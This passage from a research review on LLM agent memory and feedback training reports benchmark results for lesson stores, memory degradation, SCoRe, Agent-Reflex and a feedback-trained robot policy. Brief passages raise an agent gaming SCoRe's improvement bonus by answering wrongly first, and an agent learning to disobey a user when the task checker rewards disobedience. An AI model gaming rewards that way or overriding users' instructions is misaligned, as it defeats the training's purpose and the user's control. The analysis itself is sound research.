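| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 54 | 90 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 81 | 81 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 68 | 64 |

The trajectories did better than every kind of lesson in three of the four rows. But on WebArena, ReasoningBank's lessons beat stored trajectories by 4 to 7 points, perhaps because long logs of web pages are harder to use than short logs of household tasks. On AppWorld, ACE helped Claude Haiku 4.5 by 6 points and did not help GPT-5.4 mini. The gain with DeepSeek-V3.1 was much larger.

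Lessons can also get worse as a model keeps rewriting them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeatedly update its memory from correct solutions to 19 abstract puzzles, all of which it had solved without memory. With the memory, its accuracy on them fell to about 53 percent. This overstates the harm, because the model might have failed some of the puzzles on a second try even without memory. In ten repeated runs on 33 puzzles, accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory and 38.5 percent after ten rounds of updates.

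Stronger agents that managed their own memory also improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40 percent without memory to a peak of 58 and ended at 48. GPT-5.5 started at 78, peaked at 80 and ended at 68. Some decline from a peak is expected, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, and the tests used only 50 puzzles. But GPT-5.5 also ended five puzzles below its starting score.

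Restricting what GPT-5.4 could do in each update showed which operations caused the damage. Accuracy was 43.2 percent when the model could rewrite old lessons, 50.0 percent when it could only add new ones, and 70.0 percent when it also couldn't see the old ones while writing. With the original trajectories, accuracy was 76.6 percent. So an earlier lesson can distort later ones even if the model doesn't edit it.

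Rewriting a memory can also erase most of it in one step. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next update cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent without notes. To avoid this, ACE adds entries instead of rewriting the text.

### How a wrong lesson spreads

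A wrong lesson can affect every later task for which the agent retrieves it. *Hippo* (2026) reports a case from an experiment on the code-hosting site GitLab. One task was to list the user's repositories with more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lessons could see this answer, and its lesson advised returning "N/A" if no repository was above the threshold. The agent then retrieved the lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" each time, although the correct answers were names of repositories. It failed all eight attempts at each task, 24 in total.

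The lesson was literally true, but it gave the agent an answer without a way to check it. In a later version of the system, the writer couldn't see the answer and learned only from successes that weren't accidental. The new lesson was to open the list of projects, sort it by stars and verify the counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded.

A correct lesson can also do harm when the harness retrieves it for the wrong task. *STRATA* (2026) reports that in a ScienceWorld task about finding a living thing, a memory system called Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal. The agent followed it exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes similar cases in coding, where lessons about checking one's work also led agents to trust superficial checks.

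Deleting a wrong lesson may not remove its influence. An agent that follows the lesson produces trajectories containing the same mistake, and a model that later reads them may write the lesson again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Their evidence is a correlation between earlier and later lessons, which doesn't show that the earlier ones caused the later ones.

They did measure the effect of keeping lessons at all. In their method, the agent stores only trajectories and outcomes. For each new task, it either uses similar trajectories directly or writes a lesson from them, which the harness discards afterwards. When the harness stored the lessons for reuse instead, results were worse in all four comparisons:

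| Percent of tasks solved | Lessons discarded | Lessons stored |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama 4 Scout | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| WebShop, Llama 4 Scout | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 54.0 | 47.3 |

The loss could come from wrong lessons, correct lessons applied in the wrong place, or both. It was much larger for the weaker model on ALFWorld, so a stronger model may be better at ignoring bad advice. In the main experiment, agents with a conventional store of lessons still averaged 49.0 percent over nine combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 40.6 percent for ReAct, which had no memory. Agents that stored trajectories averaged 53.5 percent.

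Not every wrong lesson causes measurable harm. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately gave ACE harmful reflections, it stayed above the baseline unless every update was harmful. An error has more effect when the memory is small or the agent closely copies what is stored there. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) shows this with an agent that plans driving routes by imitating stored examples. The agent's results fell behind as soon as its own imperfect plans entered the memory in place of correct ones.

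Some lessons become wrong when the situation changes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 playing a puzzle game in which a control's direction reverses between levels. In all three runs, the agent carried the direction from level 4 into level 5, where it was wrong. In one run, the agent stored the corrected direction as a new fact and failed again at level 6, where the control had switched back. In the other two, the agent changed its script to require the direction as an input each time. At level 6, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions.

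## Training agents to act on feedback

Most agents in the experiments so far had fixed weights and no special training in using feedback. When such an agent gets a correct message and fails anyway, the message may have been a poor fit, or the model may have been unable to use it. Liu and colleagues mostly blame the model for the tasks that LivePlan lost, because the advice was right and the agents didn't follow it. They suggest training agents on runs that contain advice and rewarding them both for following it over the next steps and for solving the task.

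We can tell the two explanations apart by training the model while keeping the message the same. If the message then starts to help, part of the fault was in the model.

### Why copying corrections fell short

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early version of this test with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model answered a maths problem, was told that there might be an error and to correct any it found, and then answered again. It was not told whether its first answer was right.

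The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning. In one version, they trained the model to imitate cases in which it had corrected its own wrong answer. In another, they built artificial corrections by pairing wrong answers with right ones. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

| Percent of 500 maths problems | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
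|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Real corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Real corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Artificial corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Artificial corrections and unchanged right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning failed for two reasons. First, the model practised on mistakes it no longer made. As training changed its first answers, it got better at correcting the old ones in the training data but worse at correcting its own new ones. The same thing happened with code. After training on artificial corrections, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8 percent of a set of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47.3 percent, but revising its own programs lowered its score from 56.1 to 54.3 percent.

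The second reason was that the model learned to change very little. When it was trained on artificial corrections and on right answers left unchanged, it didn't turn any right answers wrong or any wrong answers right.

Reinforcement learning lets the model practise on its own current mistakes, but its ordinary form also taught the model to stop changing its answers. A model can earn the full reward by giving the best possible first answer and repeating it, so training doesn't force it to learn to correct mistakes.

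### Rewarding improvement

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, makes repetition less attractive in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those it gave before training. It therefore has to improve the second answer separately. In the second stage, both answers count. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward, leaving aside a small penalty for drifting from the original model, is

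r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

The last term is a bonus for improvement. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one gets a reward of 3, two right answers get 2, two wrong ones get 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one gets −1. The model could therefore increase its reward by answering wrongly first and then correcting itself. It doesn't seem to have done so, because 60.0 percent of its first answers were right both with and without the bonus. Removing the bonus lowered the accuracy of its second answers from 64.4 to 62.6 percent.

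After this training, the same instruction raised the model's score by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2. Most of the change came from the model leaving right answers alone, since the disruption rate fell from 30 to 2 percent while the recovery rate rose only from about 10 to 14.5 percent. By the break-even condition, the instruction would help the untrained model only if its failure rate were above 76 percent, but would help the trained model at any failure rate above 14 percent.

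On the HumanEval programming problems, better repairs mattered more. The share of programs that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9 to 15.2 percent, and the share that went from right to wrong fell from 4.9 to 3.0 percent.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether revising was worth the extra computation. A majority vote over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 answers with one revision each raised it by 10.5. SCoRe trained only one round of revision, so later rounds might not help as much. It was tested on models from 2024, and some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, have improved their answers by reviewing them without a method like SCoRe.

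### Turning failures into verified recoveries

Unlike SCoRe's instruction, feedback from an environment contains information about the particular mistake, and it can also help produce training data. In an early example, *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a second model to repair an agent's failed attempts with such feedback, then trained the agent on the repaired versions. This raised the agent's success on ALFWorld by 14 points more than training only on its own successes did.

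Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, built a larger system for agents that use tools. They created 557 simulated services, such as a hotel booking site, and made a fifth of the tool calls return errors modelled on 24,510 real error messages. Nine models attempted the tasks. A language model then compared successful and failed runs of the same task and wrote rules for avoiding or repairing the failure. One rule for hotel bookings is to treat a payment link as the start of a booking, not as proof of payment.

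Qwen3 8B, the model they wanted to train, used these rules to produce three kinds of recovery:

- The harness restored the service to its state before the first mistake, and the model continued with the rule in its context.
- The model started the whole task again with the rule in its context.
- The harness restored the same state, and a simulated user corrected the mistake in ordinary language.

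Dong and colleagues used a program to check the outcome of each run, and only successful runs entered the training data. They removed the rules from this data, so the model learned to act as if it had read them. They kept the user's messages, because real users write such messages too. Some of these messages were deliberately wrong, and the model had to succeed despite them.

The model then trained with reinforcement learning, and a quarter of its runs contained errors. For each action the model had taken, the training program compared how likely the model was to write that action with and without the rule in its context, then reinforced the words that the rule made more likely.

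| Score (percent) | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B with Reflexion | EnvScaler | Agent-Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 11.4 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 17.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 26.2 | 34.5 | 37.9 | 62.1 |
| BFCL V4 | 40.4 | 42.7 | 47.6 | 52.9 |
| ACEBench | 54.0 | 64.0 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| ToolSandbox | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.5 | 82.5 |

On VitaBench, which has long tasks such as arranging deliveries and travel, plain Qwen3 8B scored 11.4 percent. Adding Reflexion lowered its score to 6.8 percent, while Agent-Reflex scored 17.5 percent with a model of the same size. Dong and colleagues think Reflexion failed because the model that wrote the reflections had just misread the situation. If a tool returns a wrong result that looks normal, nothing in the context contradicts it.

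EnvScaler is a better comparison for judging the recoveries because it also trains a model of about this size in simulated services but doesn't teach it to recover from failures. Agent-Reflex beat it by only 1.7 points on VitaBench but by 24 on τ²-Bench. Some of Agent-Reflex's lead may come from the additional services rather than the recoveries, and most of the scores for other methods come from earlier papers instead of new runs.

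Dong and colleagues also removed one kind of recovery example at a time and tested the model on versions of τ²-Bench and VitaBench with unreliable tools and confusing users. Removing the user's corrections lowered the scores by 2.9 and 1.4 points, respectively. The scores fell most, by 4.6 and 3.4 points, without the examples that contained no written guidance and continued from just before a mistake.

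Agent-Reflex therefore mostly doesn't show how the model's response to the same message changes after training. It trained the model to need less guidance, and the benchmark scores don't measure how much better the model became at following guidance.

### Corrections that disappear before training

The same limit applies to Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, who train language agents on runs corrected midway. They address a problem with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA also competed with. GRPO runs the agent several times on each task and compares every run's reward with the group's average:

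advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. If every run fails, all the rewards and advantages are zero, and the agent learns nothing from the task. If one of eight runs succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failed run's is about −0.4.

When every run in a group fails, Chen and colleagues use copies of the same model to produce a successful one. One copy, given the criteria for success, looks for a step that would ruin the run. A second rewrites this step in the agent's own style, and a third rejects the new version if it reveals hidden information or invents a tool result. In one type of telecom task, the agent has to ask the customer to use a tool on the customer's side but keeps trying to call the tool itself. Correcting this decision can be enough for the rest of the run to succeed.

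The harness then measures how likely the agent would have been to write the corrected step without the criticism. It discards very unlikely steps, because training on them tends to be unstable. In the remaining steps, it gives extra weight to the words that the criticism made more likely.

Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3 8B's score on retail tasks from 45.6 to 67.5 percent but left its score on the telecom tasks unchanged at 36.8 percent. Chen and colleagues report that their method did consistently better than ordinary reinforcement learning across five benchmarks. Again, the agent learns to take the corrected step without the correction, which is useful if nobody will be there to correct it. But this is little evidence of whether the agent would follow a new correction.

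Several related methods also use interventions to produce better training examples. In *InT* (2026), a model replaces a wrong step in its own reasoning and trains on the replacement. *AutoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that writes instructions for a teacher model, tests them in pilot runs and selects the best runs to train a student.

In *PIVOT* (2026), a teacher takes over after the student's error, corrects it and hands the task back. According to the paper, if the teacher only scored the student's failed reasoning word by word, the student would get conflicting training signals, because the scores at the error would partly favor stopping to fix it and partly favor carrying on. Once the teacher has written the correction, its scores for the following words no longer conflict.

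### A robot policy that learned to read feedback

The clearest test of the same information before and after training uses a robot policy rather than a language agent. A robot policy turns camera images and a short instruction into movements. *ESI* (2026) trains one on runs that mix a teacher's interventions with the policy's own actions, and *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one to act on written feedback.

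The experiment used a simulated robot arm whose commands had a hidden error, or drift. The drift was either constant, with every command off by the same amount, or random, with errors that differed between episodes but stayed fixed within each one. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the intended movements with the actual ones, and a template turned its estimate into text such as "push right, slightly".

| Share of episodes completed | Constant drift | Random drift | No drift |
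|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Feedback added to the instruction, no training | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Trained to use feedback | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Before training, the feedback made the robot perform worse. The policy responded to the presence of text but not to its meaning, and it changed its movement in the same way when the feedback described the opposite drift. When there was no drift, even a 38-word note with no useful content cut its success rate from 0.96 to 0.51. This drop is a good reason for feedback experiments to include a control message that is as long as the feedback but has no useful content.

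Trying again without feedback didn't help either. The policy's success after two tries was only 0.07 under one drift and 0.40 under the other, compared with 0.84 under both when it got feedback on the second try.

### Making the policy depend on the text

To create the training data, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the drift Claude had estimated from the policy's planned movement and had the robot carry out the result. They then trained the policy to produce this corrected movement when given the matching feedback.

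But each situation came with only one message, so the policy could learn to produce the movement from the images and ignore the text. Zhang and colleagues prevented this with what they call counterfactual feedback. In half of the examples, they replaced the message with one about a different drift and changed the target movement to match. The same image might appear once with an instruction to push left and once with one to push right, so the policy had to use the text to choose the correct movement.

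They tested the parts of this method on an eighth of the training episodes:

| Share of episodes completed | Constant drift | Random drift |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected movements, no feedback text | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Corrected movements and feedback text | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| The same, with markers that separate feedback from instruction | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| The same, with counterfactual feedback | 0.82 | 0.80 |

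The control, which practised the corrected movements without feedback text, did worse than the original policy, probably because the right correction depends on the drift and an average correction fits few episodes. Counterfactual feedback brought the largest further gain under both drifts. Afterwards, the policy moved in almost exactly the direction the text described, and it moved the opposite way when the text was reversed.

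Besides changing the training, the main experiment gave the feedback only to the part of the policy that produces movements. When the part that interprets the scene read it too, the policy scored 0.02 and 0.42 after training on the smaller set, no better than without feedback. So the original problem was partly how the text reached the model.

Wording also mattered. With a two-armed robot, the policy followed the feedback much better when the text called a joint "elbow" than when it used a number. So even after training, a model can follow feedback poorly because of how it is worded.

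### False and unfamiliar guidance

The gains come with a risk, because counterfactual feedback teaches the policy to follow the text even when it describes a drift that isn't there. Without drift, success fell from 0.96 to 0.89, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to false alarms by Claude. The drop is only three episodes out of 45, but two more training runs also ended below 0.96, at 0.93 and 0.84. Across ten models that supplied the feedback, the robot's success closely tracked the accuracy of their estimates.

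A language agent would need a different kind of test, and Cheng and colleagues' pairs of true and false messages in ALFWorld are well suited because an agent that became more obedient would accept more of both. Dong and colleagues included false advice in their training, but their scores combine several kinds of confusing user behaviour and so don't show how often the trained agent accepts a true correction and rejects a false one.

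It is also unclear how far the training carries over to new kinds of guidance. The robot policy handled new wordings and drifts that changed during an episode, but every message still described a direction and a size. Learning to follow "push right, slightly" is weak evidence that a coding agent could learn to follow advice to look for a bug in a different file.

Training agents to follow instructions that conflict with the task reward is harder still. In all these experiments, good guidance helped the agent complete its task, so following it helped earn the reward. Suppose a user tells a coding agent not to post its results publicly, but the program that checks the task requires a public post. A training method that keeps only successful runs would keep only those in which the agent disobeyed. The agent could then learn to treat the user's instruction as bad advice.

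Including the instruction in the check would avoid this, and τ²-Bench already gives its agents company rules that they have to follow. Liu and colleagues propose rewarding agents for following guidance. This could also help, but it would reward them for following bad advice too unless something checks the advice first.
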